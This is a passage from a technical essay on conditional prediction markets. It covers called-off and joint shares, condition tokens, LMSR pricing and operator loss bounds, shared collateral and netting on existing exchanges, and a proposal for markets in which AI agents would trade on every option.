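The first step is the called-off purchase, rebuilt as above. The second is the sale, because selling 100 shares at 75 cents is the same as betting against B at 25 cents. In the third step, the trader hands in 75 complete sets, each containing one share of every outcome. A complete set always pays €1, so the market can redeem it immediately.

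The trader now has the whole stake back and holds 25 shares of each kind that pays if A happens, which together are equivalent to 25 A-tokens. Like the trapped profit, these tokens pay €25 if A happens and nothing otherwise, but the trader can sell them today. They sell for €10 if the market probability of A is 40%, and for €2.50 if it is 10%.

That lower figure fairly measures the trader's gain, because a €25 profit that is paid only if an unlikely condition holds is worth less than €25. An agent that can't sell that conditional profit has to wait to learn whether it will receive the money.

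Joint shares also let people insure against a specific combination of outcomes. A person who would be badly hurt if the government adopted the policy and missed the target could buy the "A and not B" share for 4 cents. Such people would bring more trade to conditional markets, as Bailey hopes, but they would also push prices away from their own beliefs because they are buying insurance.

A public price for A helps agents that know little beyond the effect of a policy. Suppose an agent believes that adopting the policy raises the chance of meeting the target by 30 points, but has no idea what the chance is in either case. The market's prices imply a rise of 20 points, from 40% to 60%. In a comment under the post, Bailey explains that no bet on this knowledge alone is safe, but that an agent that trusts the market's price for A can make a trade that is profitable on average. It bets on B given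 A and against B given not-A, in inverse proportion to the probabilities of A and not-A. With A at 10%, it buys 10 shares on the target being met if the government adopts the policy, and 1.11 shares on its being missed otherwise. The expected profit is 30 − 20 = 10 cents, whatever the chance is in each case. Called-off shares would tie up $6.67, for a return of 1.5%. The matching joint shares, which carry no refund, would cost $1.20, for a return of about 8%.

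### Does open trading on A drain money from unlikely branches?

Bailey objects to the joint-share design. If one option is obviously better, everyone expects the decision-maker to choose it. Shares that pay only under the other option then become very cheap, and there may be little money available to trade against. Agents who see a low published price for that option may also conclude that correcting its conditional price isn't worth their time.

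Bailey answers that the operator can provide the liquidity deliberately. In the worst case, it could run separate automated market makers for the conditional bets and trade away any price differences between them and the main market. Banning trade in A might not help, because people could trade it elsewhere. If nobody published the chance of A, the traders left in the unlikely branch might be the ones who couldn't estimate it.

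The worry about incentives seems misplaced insofar as it blames the contract. An agent expects to make a(q − x) on a called-off share whether or not anyone publishes a, so joint shares only make a weak incentive visible. The worry about liquidity is more serious, and Bailey's answer to it is untested. One could implement it by splitting $1,000 into 1,000 A-tokens and 1,000 not-A tokens, then stocking a market maker for B given A with the A-tokens. That market maker would still have 1,000 A-tokens to trade with if the price of A fell to 1 cent. How a single market maker spreads its money across likely and unlikely branches depends on its pricing rule.

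### Splitting, merging and the order of conditions

*SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), explains that a complete set of shares is worth $1, so an exchange that issues shares only by splitting dollars into complete sets takes no risk on the outcome. But an agent who splits a dollar still has to find someone to buy the shares it doesn't want. The operator can solve this by splitting its own money and using the shares to stock an automated market maker, but this brings back the risk of loss.

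Forecasting Technologies' *ZIP-10*, a design document for the Zeitgeist exchange, shows how to make a called-off bet this way. In the policy example, an agent splits $60 into 60 A-tokens and 60 not-A tokens, then splits the A-tokens into 60 "A and B" tokens and 60 "A and not B" tokens. At a conditional probability of 60%, it can exchange the 60 "A and not B" tokens for 40 more "A and B" tokens. If the government adopts the policy, the agent gets $100 if the country meets the target and nothing if it misses. If the government doesn't adopt the policy, the agent gets its $60 back. Buying 100 called-off shares at 60 cents would give the same payoffs.

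An agent could also have split its money on B first and then on A. The resulting "A and B" token pays in the same circumstances, but older systems treated it as a different token. Gnosis' *A short primer on Conditional Tokens* illustrates this with two questions, whether Elon Musk would step down as Tesla's chief executive by the end of 2020 and whether Tesla's shares would close the year below $300. Some traders might split on the Musk question first and others on the share price, and they would end up with separate tokens for the same joint outcome.

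This divides trade that is already thin, and the problem grows quickly, because three conditions can be split in six orders and four conditions in 24. It can also lock up an agent's money. Suppose an agent holds an "A and B" token from one order and a "not A and B" token from the other. Together they pay $1 whenever B happens, but the agent can't merge them into a B-token, so it can't combine that with a not-B token to get its dollar back. The third step of Bailey's example would fail in the same way.

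Gnosis, a blockchain company, solved this by giving each token an identifier that doesn't depend on the order. According to Gnosis' *Splitting and Merging Positions*, the identifier for a combination is the sum of its parts' identifiers. The exchange must also keep all deposits in one pool. In an example from Forecasting Technologies, a trader splits a coin on one question, splits again on another, and merges the pieces back in the opposite order. The coin enters through the first question's market and leaves through the second's, so separate accounts for the two markets wouldn't balance.

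Existing exchanges use only part of this. Polymarket issues its ordinary shares through Gnosis' framework but never nests one condition inside another. Its newer combinations do pay on joint outcomes, and traders create them by depositing dollars. The exchange Seer goes further. According to its *Conditional Markets*, users can't bet in conditional markets with the exchange's usual currency and must first obtain tokens for the condition. In its example, a bet on whether Nicolás Maduro would accept losing an election requires tokens that pay if he loses.

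### Why A-tokens close the no-trade band

Suppose an agent already holds some A-tokens that it would otherwise keep until settlement. The market offers one "A and B" token for x A-tokens. The x tokens are worth ax to the agent on average and the "A and B" token is worth aq, so the agent gains whenever

aq > ax, or simply q > x.

In the other direction, it can pay 1 − x A-tokens for an "A and not B" token, which is worthwhile whenever x > q. The probability of A cancels out, and so does the required return ρ, because the agent's money is locked up for the same time whether or not it makes the swap. The band of prices at which the agent won't trade therefore has no width. Hanson described this trade in 2003 and pointed out that the agent takes no risk on the condition, because both assets in the exchange pay only if the condition holds.

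With dollars, an agent that believes 80% and requires a 5% return would raise a price of 50 cents to 53 cents and stop. With A-tokens, it keeps swapping until the price reaches 80 cents or its tokens run out. Lockup therefore affects how many A-tokens the agent holds, but no longer the price at which it will trade. Many agents with a few A-tokens each may together move the price as far as one agent with a large holding.

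But the agent first has to get A-tokens. If it splits $1 to make this one bet and keeps the not-A token, it has made a called-off bet, and the old band applies to the decision to split. If it buys an A-token for 10 cents, it ties up much less money but takes on a bet that A happens. An agent might also already hold A-tokens from another trade. Robin Hanson's *Combos Cut Long-Shot Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a bettor who puts $99 on an event with a 99% chance and so holds a claim to $100 if the event happens. The bettor can then stake that claim on a second event, given the first. This works well for likely conditions, but few agents would hold many tokens for a condition with a 10% chance.

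For unlikely conditions, the operator could give agents the tokens itself. Suppose A has a 10% chance of happening. The operator splits $100 into 100 A-tokens and 100 not-A tokens, gives an agent the A-tokens and keeps the rest. It gets its $100 back if A does not happen, so the gift costs it $10 on average, plus $5 in lost returns if the money could have earned 5%. This moves the cost of lockup from the agent to the operator. Unless the operator prevented it, some agents would sell the tokens for cash instead of betting, but this would not change the price of B given A.

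Another approach is to make A-tokens more useful while agents wait. White (2025), in *Multiverse Finance*, considers a token that cost 89 cents and would pay $1 if Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, wasn't fired in 2025. Few lenders would accept it as collateral, since it could become worthless before they could sell it. But a lender could safely accept it as collateral for a loan of another asset that exists only if Powell keeps his job, because the collateral and the loan would become worthless at the same time. An agent could then borrow, lend and earn returns with its A-tokens within the world where A happens. White acknowledges leaving out liquidity, which is a large omission when hardly anyone expects A to happen.

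### When A and B settle at different times

The swap argument assumes that the A-token and the "A and B" token pay out on the same day. Often they don't. If the government adopts the policy, an A-token can become $1 in cash as soon as the exchange confirms it, while the "A and B" token becomes an ordinary bet on the target and pays a year later. An agent that swaps then gives up money a year earlier than it would get it back, so it buys only if

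x ≤ q/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is the return it requires over the gap. This is the band for an ordinary bet, so at ρ = 5% an agent that believes 80% buys only up to about 76 cents. The probability of A doesn't appear in the formula, so the band is no wider when A is unlikely.

Interest paid during the gap narrows the band as much as it would for an ordinary bet. If B settles before A, there is no gap to pay interest for, because the "A and B" token turns into an A-token once the exchange confirms B.

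The table compares the contracts at a conditional price of 60 cents, with A at 10 cents. It shows the joint shares both with and without the refund. Gains on the swap are relative to keeping the A-tokens. All the contracts settle on the same day.

| What the agent buys | Gain if A and B | Gain if A and not B | Gain if not A | New money tied up | Leaving early | Added exposure to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
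| Called-off share | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | $0 | $0.60 | Profit stays locked until A is decided | None |
| "A and B" share plus 0.6 "not A" shares | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | $0 | $0.60 | Can sell every share for cash | None |
| "A and B" share alone | +$0.94 | −$0.06 | −$0.06 | $0.06 | Can sell for cash | Loses the stake if A fails |
| "A and B" token, for 0.6 A-tokens already held | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | $0 | None | Can swap back into A-tokens | None |

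## Pricing linked shares with the logarithmic market scoring rule

The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) prices every joint outcome with one formula, so buying the "A and B" share also changes the price of the A-token. If each had its own market maker, a purchase of one wouldn't change the price of the other, and the conditional probability calculated from the two prices would be wrong until someone traded to correct it.

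### Costs and prices

Number the joint outcomes from 1 to n, so that exactly one of them happens. The policy example has four. Let s_i be the number of shares on outcome i that the market maker has sold so far, and let s be the whole list of these numbers. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, write the rule as a cost function:

C(s) = b ln(e^(s₁/b) + e^(s₂/b) + … + e^(sₙ/b)).

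Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is its base (about 2.718), and b is a positive number that the operator chooses. An agent whose trade changes the list from s to s′ pays C(s′) − C(s), or receives money if this is negative. For a very small purchase, the price per share of outcome i is

p_i = e^(s_i/b) / (e^(s₁/b) + e^(s₂/b) + … + e^(sₙ/b)).

The prices are always positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The price of an event that covers several outcomes is the sum of their prices. Buying one share of an event with price p raises its price by about p(1 − p)/b, so each share moves the price less when b is larger.

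Suppose b = 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the four shares cost 25 cents each. Traders then buy 197.4 shares of "policy not adopted, target met" and 238.0 of "policy not adopted, target missed". The four exponentials are now 1, 1, 7.2 and 10.8, and add up to 20. The two shares that pay if the government adopts the policy now cost 5 cents each, and the other two cost 36 and 54 cents. The market's probability of A has fallen to 10%, but its probability of B given A is still 50%, because nobody has bet on that question.

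If outcomes 1 and 2 are "A and B" and "A and not B", the conditional price is

x = p₁/(p₁ + p₂) = e^(s₁/b) / (e^(s₁/b) + e^(s₂/b)).

This is the price the LMSR would quote in a market with only those two outcomes. It doesn't depend on how likely A is.

### What an agent earns by moving the prices

Taking the logarithm of the price formula gives s_i − C(s) = b ln p_i. An agent that moves the market from prices p to prices p′ acquires s′_i − s_i shares on outcome i and pays C(s′) − C(s). If outcome i happens, its profit is

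(s′_i − s_i) − (C(s′) − C(s)) = b ln p′_i − b ln p_i = b ln(p′_i/p_i).

The agent can therefore ignore shares and choose new probabilities. Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, call such trades "edits". An edit makes money if the agent raised the probability of the outcome that occurs, and loses money if the agent lowered it.

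Suppose the agent believes that outcome i has probability q_i. If it moves the prices from p to p′, its expected profit is the sum of q_i × b ln(p′_i/p_i) over all outcomes. Moving the prices to p′ instead of q changes its expected profit by the sum of q_i × b ln(p′_i/q_i). Since ln z is at most z − 1, this sum is at most b times the sum of (p′_i − q_i), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The agent therefore can't do better than to move every price to its belief.

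This proof covers the ideal agent described earlier, which ignores how its trade affects later ones. Chen and colleagues add that honest trading can also be an equilibrium among agents that plan ahead, if their private information is independent given the true outcome. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating alone. AI agents that use the same model and read the same sources probably won't meet this independence condition.

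### The conditional trade

An agent that wants to bet only on B given A changes the conditional price from x to x′ and leaves the probability of A at a. The price of "A and B" goes from ax to ax′, the price of "A and not B" goes from a(1 − x) to a(1 − x′), and the other prices stay the same. Substituting these into b ln(p′_i/p_i), the a cancels, and the agent's profit is

- b ln(x′/x) if A and B happen,
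- b ln((1 − x′)/(1 − x)) if A happens and B doesn't,
- zero if A doesn't happen.

The profit is zero when A fails because the agent pays nothing for the trade and holds no shares that pay in that case. If x′ is above x, the agent can lose money only if A happens and B doesn't. The market maker still needs a deposit to cover that loss.

Suppose b = 100, a = 0.1 and an agent moves the market's probability of B given A from 50% to 80%. The agent gains 100 ln 1.6 = $47.00 if A and B both happen, and loses $91.63 if A happens and B doesn't. If it believes the probability of B given A is 80%, its expected profit is 0.1 × (0.8 × 47.00 − 0.2 × 91.63), or $1.93. To make this trade, it hands over 91.63 A-tokens and receives 138.63 "A and B" tokens.

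The agent can back the trade with $91.63 in cash. Alternatively, it can buy the 91.63 A-tokens at 10 cents each, for $9.16:

| What happens | Chance | Profit, backed by cash | Profit, backed by A-tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 8% | +$47.00 | +$129.47 |
| A and not B | 2% | −$91.63 | −$9.16 |
| Not A | 90% | $0 | −$9.16 |
| Expected profit | | $1.93 | $1.93 |
| Money tied up | | $91.63 | $9.16 |
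| Expected return | | 2.1% | 21% |

To get the higher return, the agent takes a risk on A, as it does with the "A and B" share alone. It loses its whole stake 92% of the time. If it thinks A has only an 8% chance, it expects to lose 29 cents with A-tokens but make $1.54 with cash.

The 10-cent price also assumes that the agent can buy A-tokens without raising their price. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock and Xia, 2011) gives the cost of buying k shares of an event with price p as b ln(p e^(k/b) + 1 − p). If the agent bought its 91.63 A-tokens from the same market maker, they would cost $13.98, which is $4.82 more than at 10 cents each, and the market's probability of A would rise from 10% to about 22%. The extra cost is more than the agent expects to make, so it would need to buy the tokens in a deeper market for A, already hold them, or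 get them from the operator.

The LMSR doesn't eliminate the no-trade band. If the agent requires a 5% return, it stops trading at 53 cents when it backs the trade with cash and at 76 cents when it buys A-tokens for 10 cents each. These are the same limits as for called-off shares and "A and B" shares at fixed prices.

It does answer part of Bailey's worry that an unlikely branch would have little money to trade against. Moving the conditional price from 50% to 80% takes 91.63 A-tokens whether A has a 10% chance or a 1% chance, so the market is equally deep in tokens. Both the tokens and the profit are worth less when A is unlikely.

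### What a conditional bet leaves unchanged

Hanson calls the LMSR modular because an agent can change the estimate it knows about without disturbing certain others. Here is the first theorem in Hanson's 2007 paper, with the letters changed to match the policy example. Under the logarithmic rule, a bet on B given A preserves the probability of A. For any event C, it also preserves the probability of C given "A and B", given "A and not B", and given "not A". It therefore preserves two independence relations:

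- If B and C were independent given A, they still are.
- If A and C were independent given B, they still are.

The proof uses the price formula, in which a trade multiplies each outcome's price by e^(change in shares/b) and then rescales all the prices to add up to 1. A conditional bet adds the same number of shares to every outcome inside "A and B", so their prices stay in the same proportions. The same is true inside "A and not B" and inside "not A". The shares gained and lost are a fair bet at current prices, which keeps the total price of "not A" constant.

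In Hanson's rain example, if market prices imply that rain on Wednesday is independent of rain on Monday given Tuesday's weather, this independence still holds after a bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday.

Other probabilities do change, as they should. In the policy example, the move from 50% to 80% raises the overall chance of meeting the target from 41% to 44%, and the chance that the government adopted the policy, given that the country met the target, from 12% to 18%. In an example from Sun and colleagues with three linked events, D, E and F, a trader raises the probability of D, given one value of F, from 52% to 70%. This raises the overall probability of D from 58% to 72% and that of E from 80% to 85%, but F's probabilities stay the same.

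Hanson's second theorem is the converse. If there are at least three outcomes, and a bet involving only two of them never changes the price of any other, then the rule must be logarithmic.

Under the quadratic rule, a trade on B given A can also change the probability of A. If outcome i happens, the rule pays 2b p_i minus b times the sum of all the squared probabilities. Suppose the four prices are again 5, 5, 36 and 54 cents, and an agent raises B given A from 50% to 80% in a trade that neither gains nor loses money if A doesn't happen. The probability of A then falls from 10% to about 9.2%, although the agent has said nothing about A. The less even split within A raises the sum of squares, which lowers the payment in every outcome, so the prices of the "not A" outcomes have to rise to keep their payments unchanged.

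The agent could instead hold the probability of A at 10%. At b = 100, its bet would then gain $5.82 if A and B both happen, lose $6.18 if A happens without B, and lose 18 cents if A fails. Since A fails nine times out of ten, the 18-cent losses would cost the agent almost half of what it expects to win from the times A happens.

### Conditions for a sensible market maker

The quadratic rule is a legitimate market maker in other respects. Abernethy, Chen and Wortman Vaughan (2011), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, set out five conditions that a market maker should meet:

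- **Path independence:** splitting a purchase into parts doesn't change its total cost.
- **Existence of instantaneous prices:** every security has a well-defined price for a very small trade.
- **Information incorporation:** buying a bundle of securities never lowers its price.
- **No arbitrage:** no bundle guarantees a profit whatever happens.
- **Expressiveness:** an agent can move prices to match any belief, at least in the limit.

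They proved that any market maker meeting these conditions must charge according to a convex cost function, whose prices never fall as an agent buys more of the same bundle. The possible prices are exactly the weighted averages of the securities' possible payments. In a market with only the "A and B" share and the A-token, the share and the token pay ($1, $1) if both events happen, ($0, $1) if only A happens and ($0, $0) if A fails. The only constraint linking their prices is therefore that the price of "A and B" can't exceed the price of A.

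Abernethy and colleagues also give a method for building such cost functions, which produces the LMSR when the designer uses b times the sum of p_i ln p_i. Other choices can produce quadratic market makers, whose prices can reach 0 or 1. If the price of A reached zero, the price of B given A would be zero divided by zero. Under the LMSR, every price stays above zero, so the conditional price is always defined. None of the five conditions covers deposits or waiting, so a market maker can meet all of them and still have a wide no-trade band.

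### The operator's worst-case loss

Agents' combined profit, and therefore the operator's loss, is b ln(final price/opening price) for the outcome that happens. The loss is largest when traders have driven that outcome's price to $1. If all n outcomes open at the same price, 1/n, the worst-case loss is

b ln n.

With b = 100 and four outcomes, the operator can lose at most $138.63, however much people trade. An operator that could afford to lose only $100 would set b = 100/ln 4, or about 72.

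Opening at unequal prices increases the operator's maximum loss. If "A and B" opens at 5 cents, the operator could lose 100 ln 20, or about $300. Chen and colleagues give the maximum loss as the opening value of the cost function, but Brown and McCormick (2026) warn in a footnote in *Carroll Mechanisms* that this can be wrong if some opening share counts are negative. For example, if the operator sets the opening prices by entering s_i = 100 ln p_i, the cost function starts at zero, but the operator could still lose about $300.

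The expected loss is lower. According to Hanson, an operator that believes its own opening prices can expect to lose at most b times their entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is and equals minus the sum of p_i ln p_i. For opening prices of 5, 5, 36 and 54 cents, the bound is $100.

A joint market on M yes-or-no events has 2^M outcomes. If they all open at the same price, its worst-case loss is

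b ln(2^M) = M × b ln 2,

which is the same as for M separate markets with the same b. At other opening prices, the joint market's expected loss is no higher than that of the separate markets, because the entropy of a joint distribution is never more than the sum of the entropies of its parts. If two events were certain to happen or fail together, and each had a 50% chance, the joint market would cost at most $69 and the separate markets $139.

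A joint market on thirty events therefore costs the operator at most $2,079 at b = 100, and agents can bet on any of the roughly one billion joint outcomes if the operator can compute the prices. Separate LMSR markets for all 870 questions of the form "B if A" could cost as much as $60,300.

The joint market is also no shallower than separate markets. Under the LMSR, the effect of buying shares on an event's price depends only on b, the number of shares and the current price, so a bet on one event moves its price exactly as far in a joint market with 30 events as in a separate market with the same b. The quadratic rule has a smaller worst-case loss, but its market gets much shallower as events are added. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2007) gives that loss from an even start as b(n − 1)/n, which is always less than b. With ten events, however, a share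 on one of them moves its price 512 times as far as it would in a separate quadratic market with the same b.

### Choosing b when the condition is unlikely

The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* interprets b as the price the operator pays per unit of information. An agent that learns something expects to gain b times the amount of information this provides about the outcome. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers is therefore worth b ln 2, or $69 at b = 100. The post suggests that b should reflect how important a question is, and that an operator might lower it after key facts become public to avoid paying for information it can get for free.

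For a conditional question, the expected payment is multiplied by a, the probability of A. An agent that knows the probability of B given A is 80% when the market price is 50% expects to make $19.27 if A is certain, but only $1.93 if A has a 10% chance. The smaller payment is reasonable if the forecast will be useful only when A happens. It is too low if a government needs the forecast to decide whether to adopt the policy, because the government uses the forecast even if it rejects the policy.

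Raising b in the joint market is an expensive way to fix this. If the opening prices are 5, 5, 36 and 54 cents and b = 100, the $100 that the operator can expect to lose divides as follows:

| Question | Most the operator expects to pay |
| --- | --- |
| Will A happen? | $32.51 |
| Will B happen, if A does? | $6.93 |
| Will B happen, if A doesn't? | $60.57 |

Only about 7% of the subsidy pays for information about B given A. Increasing b tenfold would raise all three amounts tenfold. The operator could instead run a separate market maker for B given A with b = 1,000 and void its bets if A fails. Its worst-case loss would be $693, but its expected loss would be at most $69 because it pays only if A happens. Agents would then have the same expected reward for information as on an ordinary question with b = 100, but the two market makers' prices could diverge.

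No pricing rule avoids the trade-off between depth and loss. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) points out that with a small b, tiny trades cause large price moves, while a large b commits the operator to a large subsidy. Abernethy and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss of any market maker of the kind they describe must grow at least in proportion to its minimum depth. Chen and Pennock found that for a fixed worst-case loss, some rules are deeper near even prices and others near extreme ones, but none is deeper at every price.

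A larger b also doesn't improve the agent's return on locked money, because the profit and the deposit are both proportional to b. An agent that deposits cash to move the price from 50% to 80% earns 2.1% whether b is 100 or 1,000. A larger b can, however, raise the profit enough to cover fixed costs, such as the $8 for the trial forecast that Astral Codex Ten described. For an agent that requires a 5% return and buys A-tokens at 10 cents each, b must be about 530 to cover the $8. If the agent deposits cash instead, b must be about 24,000, which could cost the operator $33,000 in a market with four outcomes. Even then, the agent would move the price only from 50 to 53 cents.

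## Letting one deposit back many conditional bets

Using the same deposit for several bets improves an agent's return on that deposit, but raising b doesn't. Sharing a deposit is safe as long as it covers the most those bets can lose together.

### The solvency rule

An account is solvent if its value is zero or more in every joint outcome. Suppose an agent has made k bets, and bet j earns a profit of g_j(i) if outcome i happens. The smallest safe deposit is

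D = −min over i of [g₁(i) + g₂(i) + … + g_k(i)],

or zero if the agent can't lose in any outcome. Probabilities don't appear in the formula. A one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a likely one, and only impossible outcomes drop out.

The cases below all use the LMSR trade from 50% to 80% at b = 100, which gains $47.00 or loses $91.63 if the condition holds.

Suppose the government will adopt at most one of two policies, each with a 10% chance of adoption, and the agent makes this trade on whether the target will be met under each policy. At least one bet will be called off, so at most one can lose, and a single $91.63 deposit covers both. The agent's expected profit doubles from $1.93 to $3.85.

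The no-trade band narrows too. If one deposit backs the same bet under several conditions that exclude each other, the sum of their probabilities replaces a in the formulas for the band. Here it is for an agent that believes 80% under every condition and requires a 5% return:

| Exclusive conditions, each with a 10% chance | Agent buys at or below | Agent sells at or above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.53 | $0.87 |
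| 2 | $0.64 | $0.84 |
| 5 | $0.73 | $0.82 |
| 10 | $0.76 | $0.81 |

With ten conditions, one of them is certain to hold, so the band is as narrow as for an ordinary bet, but only if the agent has a profitable trade under all ten. If nine of the prices already match its beliefs, the band is the one in the top row.

A condition and its opposite also can't both hold, so an agent that has deposited $91.63 to bet on the target given that the government doesn't adopt the policy can make a same-sized bet given that it does, without depositing more. The first bet uses only the agent's not-A tokens, so the agent will swap its idle A-tokens at any price below its belief. An operator that asks about both branches can therefore get a good price for the unlikely one, provided that some agents also disagree with the price in the likely one.

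Now suppose the second bet is on whether inflation falls if the central bank cuts interest rates. The cut also has a 10% chance and is independent of the policy. Both conditions could hold and both bets could lose, so the agent needs $183.26. The agent believes the chance of this is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500, but the rule still requires the deposit to cover it.

The winnings from one bet can also back another. Let C be the event that the governing party wins the next election. The agent has already deposited $91.63 and bet on B given A, and it now wants to make a trade of the same size on C:

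| What happens | Account after the first bet | After a second bet, on C given A and B | After a second bet, on C given A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | $138.63 | $185.63 | $185.63 |
| A and B, not C | $138.63 | $47.00 | $47.00 |
| A and C, not B | $0 | $0 | $47.00 |
| A, neither B nor C | $0 | $0 | −$91.63 |
| Not A | $91.63 | $91.63 | $91.63 |

The bet on C given A and B needs no new money, because the agent can lose it only after winning the first bet. The bet on C given A needs another $91.63. The check is easy with five rows, but each added event can double the number of rows.

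### Netting on today's exchanges

The two largest exchanges already apply the solvency rule within one group of related markets. Kalshi's *Collateral Return* gives the example of three candidates for US Secretary of State, at most one of whom can be confirmed. A trader buys "no" on Hillary Clinton for 60 cents and "no" on John Kerry for 70 cents. At least one of these bets must pay $1, so Kalshi takes 30 cents instead of $1.30. The trader gets another $1 if neither is confirmed.

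The saving can determine whether an agent trades. The two prices imply a 30% chance that neither candidate wins. An agent that believes the chance is 35% expects to make 5 cents, which is a return of 3.8% on a $1.30 deposit or 17% on a 30-cent deposit.

Kalshi also nets bets on different thresholds of the same number. In its example, a trader buys "yes" on more than 1 million airport check-ins for 80 cents and "no" on more than 3 million for 70 cents. At least one of the two bets must pay $1, so the trader puts up 50 cents instead of $1.50. The feature is off by default.

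Under Polymarket's *Mutually Exclusive Collateral Return*, which covers its US exchange, a trader who has sold 9,000 shares on one candidate and 1,000 on a rival must hold $9,000, not $10,000. (Polymarket puts the largest loss at $8,000, apparently by counting the rival's returned deposit as a gain, but the trader owes $9,000 if the first candidate wins.) The trader can spend the freed $1,000 only in other events. To close the smaller position, the trader must have the $1,000 available again, and Polymarket rejects the order if the money is in use elsewhere.

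That restriction follows from the solvency rule, since closing one of two offsetting bets removes the guarantee that freed the money. Kalshi likewise warns that traders who have had collateral returned may be unable to sell those positions. So an agent that nets its bets gets a better return but may need more cash to leave early or revise one forecast.

These rules do roughly what Polymarket's negRisk conversion does, without swapping the shares. None of them covers a bet on one event that is conditional on another. *Can prediction markets pass the institutional sniff test?* (Dave, Li and Newman, 2026), a comment piece, lists margining across different products among the things banks and funds would need.

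### Backing one favourite with another

Hanson uses the same principle to counter long-shot bias, the tendency of betting markets to price unlikely events too high and favourites too low. In the Overcoming Bias post, a bettor holds a claim that pays $100 if A, a 99% favourite, happens, and stakes it on B, a second 99% favourite. The bettor then has a claim that pays about $101 if both happen, and can stake that on a third.

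Suppose the market prices every favourite at 99%, whatever happens to the others, and an agent believes that each has a 99.5% chance:

| Favourites in the chain | Payout on $99 if all happen | Chance that all happen, as the agent sees it | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100.00 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | $101.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | $109.47 | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| 50 | $163.63 | 77.8% | 28.6% |

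An agent that requires a 5% return wouldn't buy a single favourite at 99 cents, because it would pay at most 94.8 cents. This underpricing of favourites is the long-shot bias. If the agent can chain ten such bets, its limit rises to 99.0 cents each.

Hanson expects risk aversion to end the chain eventually, because the chance of winning every bet becomes too low to tolerate. This happens much sooner with long shots, since two bets at 1% leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning both. But an agent doesn't have to stake everything on the whole chain. With logarithmic utility and the beliefs in the table, it wants to stake half its wealth on each favourite. An agent with $1,000 would need $5,000 to do this in ten separate markets. In a combinatorial market, it can stake half of whatever it would have left after each possible run of earlier results, and it still has 98 cents if all ten favourites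 fail. Risk aversion then limits the size of each bet more than the number of bets. But the agent has to make a separate trade for every run of results, 1,023 in all.

Correlation is a more serious limit when the favourites are weaker. The agent's second bet is on B given A, whose probability may differ from that of B alone. With two 99% favourites the difference hardly matters, because the probability of B given A can't be below 98.99%. With two 80% favourites that probability could be anywhere from 75% to 100%, so an agent that thinks B has an 82% chance overall might be wrong to pay 80 cents for B given A.

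Reusing assets this way can also mislead an operator that wants conditional beliefs. Suppose the market prices B at 60% whether or not A happens, and an agent believes the chance is 70% in both cases. If the agent's only free assets are A-tokens, it raises the price of B given A to 70% and leaves B given not-A at 60%. The prices now imply that A makes B 10 points more likely, which nobody believes. An agent with idle not-A tokens could correct this, but it would earn little for doing so if not-A is unlikely.

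### One deposit for every proposal

Yukseloglu and Larbi (2025), in *Quantum Markets*, apply shared collateral to choosing among many options. They work at Paradigm, an investment firm. Their example is which of more than 700 pending proposals to change the Ethereum blockchain its community should adopt next, if the goal is the highest price for its currency, ETH. A trader with $1 million who has a view on all of them could put less than $1,500 into each market. They propose this instead:

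1. A trader deposits money and receives the full amount as trading credits in every proposal's market, including proposals that people add later.
2. Each market predicts the price of ETH if the community adopts that proposal.
3. At the deadline, the proposal with the highest predicted price wins.
4. The market cancels all trades on the other proposals. A trader who didn't trade on the winner gets the whole deposit back.

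Only one proposal can win, so only one set of trades can lose money, and the deposit covers that loss. This is the case of the two exclusive policies, extended to 700. The credits are the same as A-tokens, or branch credits, which an agent can spend only on bets that share one condition. White's rules for splitting assets between possible worlds produce the same credits.

In the example, Alice has $1 million and finds three markets priced at $3,200, $3,000 and $100. She thinks the second and third are too low. Without shared credits, she spends everything raising the second to $3,500. With shared credits, she also raises the third to about $3,000. The second proposal wins in both cases, so correcting the third price adds nothing to her profit. She has no reason to do it unless she thinks the third proposal might win.

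One deposit can serve hundreds of proposals, as claimed, as far as capital is concerned. Suppose 700 proposals are equally likely to win and each market is a yes-or-no question. With a separate deposit for each market, an agent that thinks yes is 80% likely and requires a 5% return would buy only below 2 cents and sell only above 99 cents. With one deposit for all of them, the limits are 76 and 81 cents if the agent disagrees with the price in every market, and 18 and 96 cents if it disagrees in only ten.

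Even when one deposit backs many bets, researching a proposal that is unlikely to win earns little. At b = 100, moving a price from 50% to 80% earns $19.27 on average if the condition is certain to be met, but less than 3 cents if the proposal has a 1 in 700 chance of winning. That wouldn't pay for an $8 forecast. Yukseloglu and Larbi imagine AI agents submitting 100,000 proposals for one decision, at an inference cost approaching zero. If all of these were equally likely to win, researching each would earn about 0.02 cents on average.

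The operator could restore the reward with deeper markets, but it would need b = 70,000 to make each of the 700 proposals worth as much to an agent as an ordinary question. Its worst-case loss would be about $48,500, since only the winner's market maker pays out. But moving a price from 50% to 80% would then take a deposit of $64,140, the same as 700 ordinary markets at b = 100 would take together, so sharing the deposit only makes up for the cancelled bets. An agent with $1,000 could move the price only from 50% to 50.7%.

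Agents would probably concentrate on the few proposals that look likely to win, which may be good enough for picking a winner. An agent that discovers an overlooked proposal also does better than the averages suggest, because its purchases raise the chance that the proposal wins. But an agent that discovers the leading proposal is overrated earns nothing if it sells until that proposal drops to second place, because the market then cancels the sales.

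Paradigm invests in prediction markets and joined three successive funding rounds for Kalshi in 2025, according to The Defiant's *Paradigm develops prediction markets trading terminal for pro traders*. This doesn't affect the argument about capital, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to want evidence for the broader claim that AI agents could trade on every proposal "at the cost of inference".

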